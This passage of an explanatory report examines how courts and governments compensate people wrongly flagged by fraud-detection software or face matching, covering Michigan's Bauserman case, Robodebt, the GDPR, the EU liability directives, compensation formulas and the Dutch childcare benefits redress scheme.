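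By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let the case continue as a class action, which left four plaintiffs. The evidence showed that all four had stopped receiving benefits before the software accused them. The agency had sent them notices of their right to appeal, then took their money months or years later. The court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had established that this procedure was unlawful (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, FindLaw). It did not decide whether the procedure was unlawful, so officials who use similar forms in future could raise the same defence.

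The US Supreme Court still enforces qualified immunity. In March 2026 it granted immunity to a Vermont officer who had used a painful wristlock on a protester, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026). The detective who had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested has so far failed to get immunity, perhaps because courts have long forbidden arrests without probable cause.

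Cities cannot plead qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell* (1978), the plaintiff must show that a policy or custom of the city caused the violation. Poor training can count as such a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights.

Jason Killinger's case against Reno depends on this rule. According to Biometric Update, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, argue that the city is liable because it did not teach officers that a similarity score is not the probability of a correct identification. Angela Lipps also blames her arrest on Fargo's policies and training. Fargo argues, among other defences, that any fault lies with Lipps or with others outside its control, Biometric Update reports.

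The *Monell* rule can leave a victim with nobody to claim from. Florence, Kentucky, had a written policy against relying on a face match alone, so a detective who did so was violating it. If the detective also had immunity, Osorio could win nothing even if the arrest was unlawful.

Section 1983 does not cover federal agencies such as the IRS. Federal courts used to allow some damages claims directly under the US Constitution, but the Supreme Court has nearly ended them. It held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that plaintiffs generally need a law from Congress allowing the claim, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

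### Michigan's damages ruling

Michigan's own courts gave claimants another route. Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. In December the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money. The agency argued that its appeal process was a sufficient remedy.

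The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of the Michigan Constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. An adequate remedy must protect the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The agency's appeals process did not, because administrative agencies cannot decide constitutional questions or award damages for consequential loss.

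The majority also rejected the *Monell* limit for claims against the state, so claimants do not have to prove a policy or custom. The court held that the claimants could seek damages but did not decide whether their allegations were true.

Justice David Viviano, who dissented, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who joined the majority, expected few such claims to succeed, because a refund or a further hearing would often be an adequate remedy. She said the legislature could limit the state's liability by writing adequate remedies into law. Her approach would encourage agencies to correct mistakes quickly, but some people might get nothing for the harm they suffered before the correction.

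A time limit excluded many of the people whom the software had accused. The software had been in use since October 2013, but claimants had six months from the date they first lost money. Because Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, the class could include only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) acknowledges that this reduced the number of people eligible for payment.

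The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,200 people were due a share, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), or an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost, and that people who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more. By comparison, the agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, though it had not collected money on all of them.

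### Robodebt and the duty of care

Australia's constitution has no bill of rights, so the people who sued over Robodebt, a scheme that calculated debts from averaged income, relied on general private law. Qian (2025) discusses their lawyers' claims in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*.

The claimants argued unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had no legal right to keep what people had paid towards invalid debts. This claim recovers the money and was the effective basis for the first settlement, but it does not normally compensate for a lost home or an illness.

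Negligence could cover such harm, but a claimant must show that the government owed them a duty of care. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, doubted that the claimants could do so. No existing category of duty fitted the case. When a proposed duty is new, Australian courts weigh the "salient features" of the relationship, such as how much control the defendant had and how vulnerable the claimant was. Murphy stressed how powerless the claimants were, but considered the claim untested and unlikely to succeed. Courts are also generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, or to impose a duty that might conflict with an agency's duties under statute.

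In 2024 the lawyers sought to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires proof that officials knew they were exceeding their powers or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. That is much harder to prove than carelessness. Both rounds ended in settlements, so no court finally decided whether the government had owed a duty of care or committed misfeasance.

Qian argues from two English rulings of the 1970s that courts should recognise a duty of care. In *Dorset Yacht*, officers went to bed instead of supervising young offenders, who then damaged a yacht. The court would not review the policy of giving the offenders more freedom, but it would review carelessness in carrying it out. In *Dutton*, a council was liable after its inspector carelessly approved a building. Qian reasons that a government may choose to use software against welfare fraud, but must take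 care in designing and running it.

English judges later overruled *Dutton* on financial loss, the most common harm from a false debt, which weakens the argument. Qian accepts this but still finds the reasoning about control useful, because an agency controls the whole process and a claimant can do little about it.

### Compensation under EU data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person claim compensation from an organisation, including a public body, that harmed them, financially or otherwise, by breaking data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the conditions in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The case concerned an Austrian company that sold addresses for targeted advertising and had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies. One man, who had not consented, felt insulted and exposed by the result and claimed €1,000. The Austrian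 courts rejected his claim because they considered his feelings not serious enough.

The Court of Justice held that a claimant must show a breach, harm and a causal link between them. National courts cannot require the harm to be serious, because the threshold would vary from one court to another, but the claimant must still prove that any upset was real harm.

Article 82 compensates people but does not punish the organisation. Compensation should cover all the damage, punitive damages are not required, and national law determines how to calculate the amount. In a judgment of 20 June 2024 the court confirmed that the criteria for setting fines do not apply to compensation. An agency that ignored thousands of complaints therefore owes a claimant no more than one that made an honest mistake, if the harm is the same. Fines could punish the worse agency, but the GDPR lets each country decide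 whether its public bodies can be fined.

A wrongly flagged person may find the breach the hardest part of a claim to prove. If software stops a benefit with no meaningful human involvement and no law authorises this, the agency has breached Article 22, and the claimant can seek the cost of an eviction that followed. If a law authorises the system and provides proper safeguards, the claimant needs to find another breach, such as the use of inaccurate records.

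Once the claimant proves a breach and the resulting harm, the organisation is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. It cannot simply blame an employee (Timelex, *Recent CJEU judgements concerning the right to compensation under Art. 82 GDPR*). A European city therefore could not defend itself, as an American one can, by arguing that an officer broke its policy.

### Two EU directives on software

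The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective program can claim from its maker without proving that the maker was careless, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

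The directive will probably help few people who are wrongly flagged, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a claimant who developed depression after a false accusation might have a case. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It is also unclear when a fraud filter is defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a filter can work as designed even though most of its flags are false.

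The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have covered any harm that national law recognises, including financial loss. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. For example, if a welfare agency had failed to monitor its software as the instructions required, the agency might have had to prove that this failure did not cause the false flag.

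In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants now depend on national rules of evidence and on their GDPR right to see their own data. That data may show what an agency recorded about them, but it will seldom show how often the system was wrong about other people.

### The argument for strict liability

All these routes except product liability and unjust enrichment require proof that someone broke a duty or violated a right. Under strict liability, an agency would pay for the harm whenever it acted on a false flag, even if it had been careful.

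Supporters can argue that this is fairer. In the invented benefits agency, careful reviewers still leave 5,880 people with false flags. If the average harm is £545, the total is £3.2 million. Under a negligence rule, these people would probably get nothing because the agency took reasonable care, even though everyone else benefits from the money the system saves.

Strict liability also makes a claim easier to prove. *Technology and Public Law* says that after such scandals it is hard to identify who was responsible, because ministers, managers and technical staff each made only some of the decisions. Under strict liability, a claimant would not need to find out which of them was at fault.

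Compensation can also encourage agencies to check flags. In the invented example, checking every flag costs the agency £3.6 million in staff time and wrong claims that reviewers let through. The table adds the compensation the agency would owe at £545 per person.

| Innocent people who receive compensation | Cost to the agency without checks | Cost to the agency with careful checks |
|---|---|---|
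| None | £0 | £3.6 million |
| One in ten | £1.6 million | £4.0 million |
| All | £16.0 million | £6.9 million |

If every innocent person receives compensation, the agency saves about £9 million by checking. If only one in ten does, the agency saves money by not checking, even though the law makes it liable for every error. Checking becomes cheaper once about 28 percent of innocent people receive compensation. In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7 percent of fraud findings, so strict liability might change little there unless the agency paid people without waiting for a claim. Strict liability would also have little effect if the money came from a central fund, because the managers who choose the software would not see the cost in their own budgets.

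### Cost and caution

The cost of strict liability would vary greatly between systems. HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout stopped payments to about 14,400 eligible people. Paying each of them £250 would have cost £3.6 million, or 6 percent of the £60 million HMRC says it saved. If Michigan had paid the average settlement share for each of its 44,000 reversed findings, it would have owed about $275 million. That figure probably overstates the harm, because some of those people never lost money, but it is more than four times the roughly $60 million collected through the software in four years. A bill that large would be a good reason not to run such a system.

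The objection to compensation is stronger when an action is mild but affects a huge number of people. In 2024 the IRS filters flagged 2.4 million legitimate tax returns. Paying $100 for each would cost $240 million a year, even though many of those taxpayers may hardly have noticed the delay. A legislature could exclude short delays, but then a family that could not pay the rent during one would have no claim.

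Critics also worry that agencies would avoid good tools. Suppose the invented agency must pay for errors by its software but not for errors by its staff. It could avoid paying the £16 million by going back to caseworkers without software. If they made more mistakes than the software, more innocent people would face penalties, and none would receive compensation.

Applying the same liability to human errors would remove this incentive, because the agency would save money by choosing whichever method harmed fewer people. But it would cost more, and officials might become too reluctant to stop real fraud if they had to pay for false flags but not for losses from fraud.

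Qian doubts that liability must discourage innovation, because clear legal limits could let officials use software with less fear of lawsuits. But Qian argues for a duty to take reasonable care, which an agency can meet, whereas under strict liability even a careful agency pays for its mistakes.

A legislature could instead presume that the agency was at fault unless it proves that it checked the flag properly. The claimant would not need inside knowledge of the software, and the agency would have a reason to record what each reviewer looked at. If the invented agency kept such records, it would owe nothing to the 5,880 people whom its careful reviewers failed to clear.

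## Ways to set compensation in proportion to harm

Courts and lawmakers disagree about the purpose of paying wrongly flagged people who have a legal claim. Some try to restore what each person lost, while others pay everyone in a category the same amount. A payment can also exceed the loss, to make agencies more careful, or cover only the money the agency took.

### Restoring what each person lost

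English courts assess each claimant's loss separately. Under a principle from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880), damages should put people where they would be if the wrong had never happened. Barristers at Landmark Chambers call damages an imperfect solution when the loss is not financial.

In *Watson v Chief Constable of Humberside Police* (2026), the High Court awarded £59,565.53 to a man whom police had unlawfully arrested. The case did not involve software, but an arrest after a false flag could cause the same kinds of loss. The award included £14,000 for four months of lost welding work, £4,882 for unpaid care, £19,350 for pain and psychiatric injury and £6,333 for the detention itself. The other £15,000 was punishment for the officers' lies about the arrest.

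The main reason to assess each loss is that the same mistake can do very different amounts of damage. If everyone receives the same sum, a family that loses its home is left uncompensated for most of its loss.

The assessor has to decide what would have happened if the wrong had not occurred. Humberside Police argued that officers who understood the law would still have arrested Watson, in which case he would have received only a token sum. The judge rejected that argument. The same question would arise over Michigan's reversed fraud findings, most of which concerned people who had been overpaid by mistake. Restoring them to the position they would have been in would mean refunding the penalty but not the overpayment.

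Individual assessment is also slow and expensive. The judge ordered the police to pay £100,000 towards Watson's legal costs, more than the damages, and left the final amount to be decided later. The National Audit Office (2024) found that some British compensation claims depend on evidence of events decades earlier. According to a UK Parliament committee paper, too many victims have had to pay for legal advice to get through complex schemes. Compensation for lost earnings also gives more to people who earned more, so a claimant without a job may get much less for the same months in jail.

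### Fixed sums

Supporters of a fixed sum value speed and equal treatment. Everyone who suffered the same wrong gets the same payment, and nobody has to prove the value of their losses. The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) covers one scheme for people who ran local post offices and were wrongly held liable by the Post Office for shortfalls. Once officials had a complete claim, a fixed sum took an average of 24 working days to pay, and a full assessment took 147. People with complicated losses were probably more likely to choose the full assessment, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

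Britain's business department, which runs that scheme, acknowledges that fixed sums carry a greater risk of fraud and of paying people too much or too little. The National Audit Office concludes that officials must accept some risk of overpaying if they want people to get their money without unreasonable delay.

A fixed sum also spares people from describing a painful period of their lives to a stranger, although some want to be heard. In the Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, the ombudsman and the National Audit Office argue that a scheme must do more than calculate losses and pay for them, because it is another encounter with the state and can make the original failure worse.

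### Paying more than the loss

The main economic argument for paying more than the loss is that some people never claim. If one in ten wrongly flagged people claims and receives full compensation, the agency pays for a tenth of the harm it causes. To bear the whole cost, it would have to pay each successful claimant ten times the loss. In Michigan, where people appealed about 7 percent of fraud findings, the multiple would be about 14. Claimants would receive a windfall unless the law put the extra money into a fund for finding people who had not claimed.

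English courts award extra damages for a different reason, to punish. These "exemplary" damages depend on how badly officials behaved, not on how many victims stayed silent, so they would rarely apply to an honest mistake in a program. Juries once had little guidance on the amounts. In the cases behind the 1997 judgment in *Thompson and Hsu*, which BAILII reproduces, one jury had awarded a woman £1,500 for her losses and £50,000 as punishment, and another had awarded a man £20,000 and £200,000.

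The Court of Appeal then set limits, with an "absolute maximum" of £50,000 for cases that directly involved officers of at least the rank of superintendent. Goldsmith Chambers (2021) put that at about £93,000 in 2021 money. In a later case the court let three men share £150,000, although the police argued that this broke the limit.

### Returning only what the agency took

The cheapest option is to refund the money and pay nothing more. Compensation comes out of taxes or the budgets of other public services, and compensating thousands of people can be expensive even if each lost little. Claimants don't need to provide evidence for a refund, because the agency already knows how much it took. Officials are also freer to stop suspicious payments. The first Robodebt settlement in effect took this approach.

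A refund alone does not compensate people for the time they went without their money. Someone who wrongly repays £5,400 over three years has in effect given the state an interest-free loan. Refunds also do not help people from whom the agency took no money. Angela Lipps spent 163 days in custody after a false face match, but she would get nothing under a refund-only rule because the police had collected no debt from her.

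### Rates for time in custody

Germany pays innocent detainees a flat rate, currently €75 a day. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Gesetzes über die Entschädigung für Strafverfolgungsmaßnahmen* (2024), a bill to reform the scheme, the rate covers only non-material harm such as the loss of freedom. Detainees have to prove lost earnings and other financial losses separately. At the current rate, Lipps would have received €12,225 for her 163 days.

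That bill lapsed with the last parliament. A new draft from 2026 would raise the rate to €100 a day, and to €150 from the 183rd day. The 2024 bill would have paid €200 a day from that point, but the German states, which run most prisons and courts, objected. The draft also makes clear that officials may not deduct what a detainee saved on food and lodging.

| Time in custody | Current law | 2026 draft | 2024 bill |
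|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | €2,250 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| 182 days | €13,650 | €18,200 | €18,200 |
| 365 days | €27,375 | €45,650 | €54,800 |

The German Federal Bar (BRAK) welcomes the increase in its *Stellungnahme Nr. 54* (2026) but calls the 182-day threshold a political choice. It argues that a detainee can lose a job or suffer psychological harm within days, and that someone released just before the threshold gets nothing extra. The Bar would prefer a higher rate for every day, or one that rises gradually. It also wants the law to cover other measures, such as long freezes on a person's assets.

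Under English guidance on wrongful arrest, the amount for each hour falls as detention continues. A 1997 judgment suggested about £500 for the first hour of a straightforward wrongful arrest and about £3,000 for 24 hours, according to Nelsons' *Damages For False Imprisonment & Malicious Prosecution*. Iain Gould, a solicitor who represents claimants, updates these figures to about £1,300 and £8,000 in *Dark Night in a Cell* (2024). At the updated first-hour rate, 24 hours would come to £31,200. The court set a higher rate for the first hour because of the initial shock of arrest. Gould answers that the anguish often lasts long after release, and he uses psychological evidence to claim for it separately.

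Germany pays far less per day than England but covers people whom English law leaves out. A German detainee can qualify after an acquittal or a dropped case even if the police did nothing wrong, while a claimant in England gets nothing if the police prove that the detention was lawful.

In the United States, a federal statute allows up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or about $137 a day, and twice as much for time on death row. Texas pays $80,000 a year. Both laws apply to wrongly convicted people, so neither would cover Lipps or anyone else held and released without a conviction.

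The English and German scales make sense over different periods. After an unexpected arrest, the first day in detention is probably worse than the tenth. Over months, a detainee loses work, housing and contact with family, so the harm from each further month may grow. A fair scale could combine a large sum for the first day with a daily rate that does not fall afterwards.

### Bands for distress

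Distress has no market price, so British employment judges use three bands to set compensation for distress when an employer has discriminated against someone. These are called the Vento bands, after a 2002 case. *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (Employment Tribunals, 2026) gives the amounts for claims from 6 April 2026.

| Band | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower, for less serious cases | £1,300 to £12,600 |
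| Middle | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper, for the most serious cases | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Judges can exceed the upper limit in the most exceptional cases. The senior employment judges adjust the bands for inflation every year, using an index that they acknowledge has shortcomings.

Bands narrow disputes over the amount but still leave room for them, since the top of the middle band is three times the bottom. They also need a rule against paying twice for the same harm. The English sums for the first hours in custody already cover the shock of arrest, so a separate distress payment should cover only distress that lasts beyond it, such as a continuing fear of the police. The law firm DWF reports that in the case involving the £150,000, one of the three men, Jonathan Rees, received separate awards of £60,000 for loss of liberty and £27,000 for distress, plus £18,000 for aggravating circumstances.

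### A formula for three people

An agency could put these scales together and add up six amounts:

compensation = money withheld or taken + interest + proven consequential loss + payment for lost liberty + payment for distress + addition for slow correction.

Suppose an agency pays simple interest of 8 percent a year, only on the money it withheld or took. Similarly, English courts can refuse interest on distress awards but still adjust them for inflation, according to the UK Police Law Blog. For loss of liberty, the agency pays £8,000 for the first day and £100 for each further day. It uses the Vento bands to set distress payments. If correction takes more than four weeks after the person disputes the flag, the agency pays £25 for each additional week, similar to the penalties Dutch agencies owe for late decisions.

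Maya claims a benefit of £100 a week. The agency stops it for six weeks, then accepts that she was eligible and pays her the £600 it withheld. She disputed the decision after a week. She has £120 in overdraft and late-payment fees, and her distress falls at the bottom of the lower band.

Tom receives a demand for a debt he does not owe and repays £150 a month for three years, or £5,400 in all. He disputes the debt from the start. He takes out a loan to keep up the payments and pays £1,100 in interest on it. His distress falls in the middle of the lower band.

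Daniel spends 182 days in jail after a false face match. He loses 26 weeks' pay at £500 a week, plus a car and belongings worth £9,000. His distress after release falls midway through the middle band.

| | Maya | Tom | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money withheld or taken | £600 | £5,400 | £0 |
| Interest | £3 | £630 | £0 |
| Proven consequential loss | £120 | £1,100 | £22,000 |
| Lost liberty | £0 | £0 | £26,100 |
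| Distress | £1,300 | £6,950 | £25,150 |
| Slow correction | £25 | £3,800 | £550 |
| **Total** | **£2,048** | **£17,880** | **£73,800** |

Daniel's total is 36 times Maya's. To compare the formula with one fixed sum for everyone, suppose 100 people claim, 90 of them like Maya, nine like Tom and one like Daniel. The formula would cost £419,040, or about £4,190 each. If everyone received £4,190, Maya would get twice her assessed loss, Tom less than a quarter of his and Daniel about 6 percent. Tom would get less than he had repaid. Refunds alone would cost £102,600, about a quarter as much as the formula, and leave Daniel with nothing.

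Offering a choice between a fixed sum and an assessment works better than offering either alone. If the agency offers £2,500 to anyone who gives up the assessment, people like Maya have good reason to accept, because the offer is £452 more than the formula gives them. The agency saves money if an assessment costs more than £452, which is about eleven hours of staff time at the £40 an hour assumed earlier.

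But Tom may also accept the £2,500 if he is short of money, because an assessment could take a year or more. The agency could avoid this by paying him £2,500 at once and letting him claim the rest later. Most of the British schemes that the National Audit Office examined make such interim payments.

The totals depend heavily on numbers that a legislature would have to choose. Distress makes up almost two-thirds of Maya's payment, and some people would think £1,300 too much for six weeks' delay. Paying £1,300 to each of the 14,400 eligible people in HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout would have cost £18.7 million, nearly a third of what HMRC says it saved. A smaller distress payment for short delays would lower that cost without changing Tom's or Daniel's payment.

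### Whether paying changes what agencies do

In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that having to pay for harm does not affect governments as it affects companies, which can compare the payment with their profit. Officials do not keep the money that a policy saves or pay the damages themselves. They respond to votes and political pressure, so a payment deters them only if it hurts them politically.

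Compensation might not deter a government from running a harmful programme. In the Child Benefit case, giving £250 to every eligible claimant who lost payments in the first rollout would have cost about 10p for each income tax payer in Britain, which few voters would notice. If most voters approve of a crackdown on fraud, they may accept the damages as part of its cost. Compensation could even make a harmful programme easier to keep, because people who have been paid have less reason to campaign against it.

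One reply to Levinson is that damages use money politicians would rather spend on something else, which makes them a political cost even if voters do not notice. *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles, 2001) also argues that damages discourage misconduct wherever officials have no immunity. According to Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, Gilles adds that lawsuits bring out information and show who was at fault. A formula that pays people quietly would lose this benefit unless the agency published how much it paid and for which errors.

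When people win money from American police, the officers almost never pay it. Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined 81 police agencies and found that over six years, officers paid 0.02 percent, or roughly $150,000, of the more than $735 million claimants received. No officer paid any part of a punitive award, so taxpayers paid those awards.

Making officers pay would strengthen the incentive but could leave victims without compensation. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that some cities are refusing to pay the damages their officers owe, and Schwartz told the publication that plaintiffs will suffer as a result. Lipps is seeking $10 million, far more than a detective is likely to have.

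Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016) found that half of the police agencies in 100 jurisdictions, including 36 of the 62 largest, contributed in some way to paying for lawsuits against them, though many scholars had assumed that the money came from a city's general funds and cost the police department nothing. Some cities, however, give the police a separate allowance for lawsuits, take back whatever is left over and cover any excess, so a department there can pay out millions without losing any money for patrols or training.

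Small towns face more pressure because they usually buy insurance. After several lawsuits, an insurer may demand new policies or staff changes before it renews the cover. Schwartz found that some police agencies that refused lost their insurance and ceased to exist. Even an agency that pays nothing towards the premiums can face this threat. The LPE Project reports that about 30 percent of mid-sized cities also buy cover directly from commercial insurers.

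John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found that insurers influence police training and rules on car chases and the use of force. But some small towns have policies that pay from the first dollar, which removes much of their reason to prevent claims. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), he suggests that regulators could make these towns pay part of every loss. According to University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport on “How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police”*, there is too little data to prove that insurance has reduced misconduct claims. Sceptics also argue that insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and that most of what insurers demand only makes up for this.

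Better evidence comes from Vallejo, California, a city with a long record of costly police lawsuits. Until 2018 it shared the cost of claims with other local governments in a pool, and each member's contribution depended mainly on its payroll. After Vallejo's claims reached 266 percent of the expected level in one year, the pool decided to raise the amount the city had to pay itself from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left and bought market insurance with a $2 million deductible. Its yearly contribution rose from about $392,000 to $853,000, and later to $2.4 million.

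Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, used data from 893 other California agencies to model how Vallejo would have done if its insurance had not changed. From about the eighth month, Vallejo police solved roughly 30 more violent crimes a month than the model predicted. They had previously averaged 34 a month. Between 2018 and 2019, public complaints about officers fell from 34 to 11, while the department's own investigations of its officers rose from 6 to 12. Clark ran the same test on 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, and only one showed a larger effect.

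These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about wrongful arrests. A violent crime counts as solved when police arrest and charge someone and hand the case over for prosecution, so some arrests of innocent people would count as successes. The complaint figures cover only two years. Vallejo also appointed a risk manager at about the same time, so the effect of the insurance can't be separated from that of closer management. And the city would have had to pay a much larger share of its own costs even if it had stayed in the pool.

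A national tax or welfare agency usually has no insurer that could threaten to withdraw cover. A finance ministry could apply similar pressure by taking compensation out of the budget of the unit that runs the software and refusing to replace the money. The unit would then have a reason to check flags, but also a reason to reject valid claims, so someone outside the agency should decide the claims. Of the seven British schemes that the National Audit Office examined, only the one for people infected by contaminated blood is independent of the body responsible for the harm.

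The addition for slow correction has a similar weakness if only people who dispute a flag receive it. In the invented benefits agency, paying £25 a week to all 29,400 people with false flags would cost £735,000 for each week of delay, so two weeks' delay would cost more than the £948,000 of staff time needed to review every flag. Paying only the 7 percent who dispute a flag would cost about £51,000 a week, and the agency could delay for more than four months before the payments exceeded the cost of the reviews.

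An agency that never admits a mistake pays nothing under either rule. To prevent this, an outside auditor could investigate a random sample of flags, estimate the total number of false flags and charge the agency for all of them. The money left over after paying known victims could fund the search for the others.

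## What four compensation efforts paid and how long they took

However a government sets compensation, it also has to find the people it harmed, examine their losses and pay them. The Netherlands, Australia and Britain have all done this after wrongly pursuing large numbers of people, and Britain has done it twice.

| Payment | Who qualified | How the sum was set | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
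| Dutch main payment | Parents treated unfairly over childcare benefit | Assessment, with a €30,000 minimum | about 43,750 | €40,400 |
| Dutch payment for further loss, main route | Recognised parents who had lost more | Fixed amounts for each kind of harm | about 1,700 | €76,000 |
| Dutch payment to children | Children of recognised parents | Fixed by age | about 115,400 | €7,000 |
| Robodebt, second settlement | Registered members of a class action | Shares of a negotiated total | about 125,000 | A$3,800 |
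| Post Office Horizon | People wrongly held liable for shortfalls | Fixed sum or assessment | over 14,000 | about £124,000 |
| Child Benefit | Eligible people whose payments had stopped | Case by case | 51 | £63 |

These averages hide wide differences. About 60 percent of the Dutch parents received exactly €30,000, while nearly 1,900 received more than €90,000. The average for Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, combines payments to people who covered a shortfall from their savings with payments to people who went to prison. The Child Benefit average leaves out more than 14,000 eligible people who temporarily lost payments and received no compensation.

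### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the exact amount later. For more than a decade, the tax authority's benefits office demanded large repayments from parents over missing documents or small errors. A parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of the cost could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The office also labelled some parents guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which usually barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

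From 2013, a risk model selected some of the parents by scoring applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score, a practice the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers did not know why the model had selected a case. The rules also let reviewers turn a minor error into a ruinous debt.

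The model was not the only cause of the scandal. Some of the unfair demands date from before 2013, and investigators also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. Eligibility for compensation therefore does not depend on whether software flagged a parent.

### A minimum of €30,000

The Dutch effort is by far the most expensive of the four. The government expects to spend €11.6 billion, according to *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), a review of the finance ministry by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit. Work began in late 2019 with parents from one investigation. In April 2020 the responsible minister expected it to last until at least the end of 2021, according to an earlier Algemene Rekenkamer document. The ministry finished almost all of the main assessments at the end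 of 2025 and now aims to complete the payments by the end of 2027.

About 69,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the ministry recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026). One ground for recognition is that the benefits office was biased against the parent. Assessors look for signs of bias, such as the office stopping the benefit without considering the individual case, asking for far too many documents, or refusing the benefit over the slightest irregularity. They give most weight to the parent's own account.

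Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, a minimum the government announced in December 2020. If the assessment comes to €12,000, the state adds €18,000. If the parent later proves another €50,000 of loss, the state deducts that €18,000 and pays €32,000 more, for a total of €62,000.

Members of parliament asked how often the minimum exceeded the real damage. In *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry gave the average payment (€40,400) and the share of parents who received the minimum (60 percent), but did not estimate the excess. Those two figures imply that the other 40 percent received about €56,000 on average.

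The €30,000 minimum was meant to bring quick relief, so the ministry first gave each applicant a short test and made the full assessment later. The short test rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, a third of all recognised parents. Any of these parents who had accepted the first decision as final would have missed out on at least €30,000.

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the scheme had also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. When the benefits office could not show that it had sent letters before stopping payments, assessors had assumed that it gave no warning. If NRC's number is right and each of those parents received only the minimum, the wrongful payments would total €600 million.

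The ministry rejects the report. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, argues that an archive of outgoing letters cannot show whether or how a parent replied, and that parents often qualify on several grounds at once. She refuses to reassess the parents because the government promised they could keep the money. The promise is sensible, since the same authority once pursued these people for repayments, but without reassessment nobody will learn how many payments were mistaken.

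### The wait for actual loss

Many parents lost more than the main payment covered, such as a house, a job or their health. At first, they could claim the rest from a committee that examined each person's actual loss. By March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee, and clearing the queue would have taken 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

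The government therefore asked them to choose one of two newer routes. A foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), runs one, in which parents tell their story and an analyst works out an offer. The ministry runs the other, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), which parents can complete online with a lawyer or another parent who has been through the process. Both use the same fixed amounts for different kinds of harm and normally end in a settlement agreement.

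The newer routes require much less proof than the committee did. Parents support some items with documents and others with only an explanation, according to a ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. MijnHerstel still began slowly. In July 2026, seven months after it opened, more than 2,300 parents were using it, nearly 500 had received an offer and 75 had finished, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller*.

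Since late September 2026 parents can also ask for an individual calculation. It suits people whose losses far exceed the fixed amounts, for example because a business failed or an illness permanently reduced their income. The parent has to make it plausible that the benefit demands caused the loss and show how large it was, so the result can be lower than the fixed amounts. A parent with a strong case for €60,000 in fixed amounts and an even chance of proving €100,000 individually would do better on average with the fixed amounts, unless they would still receive at least €20,000 without proving the larger loss.

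When the ministry's redress organisation missed the legal deadline on a claim, parents could go to court, where judges set a new deadline and a daily penalty for missing it. By the end of 2025, judges had set 17,937 of these deadlines, and the organisation had missed 14,083 (79 percent).

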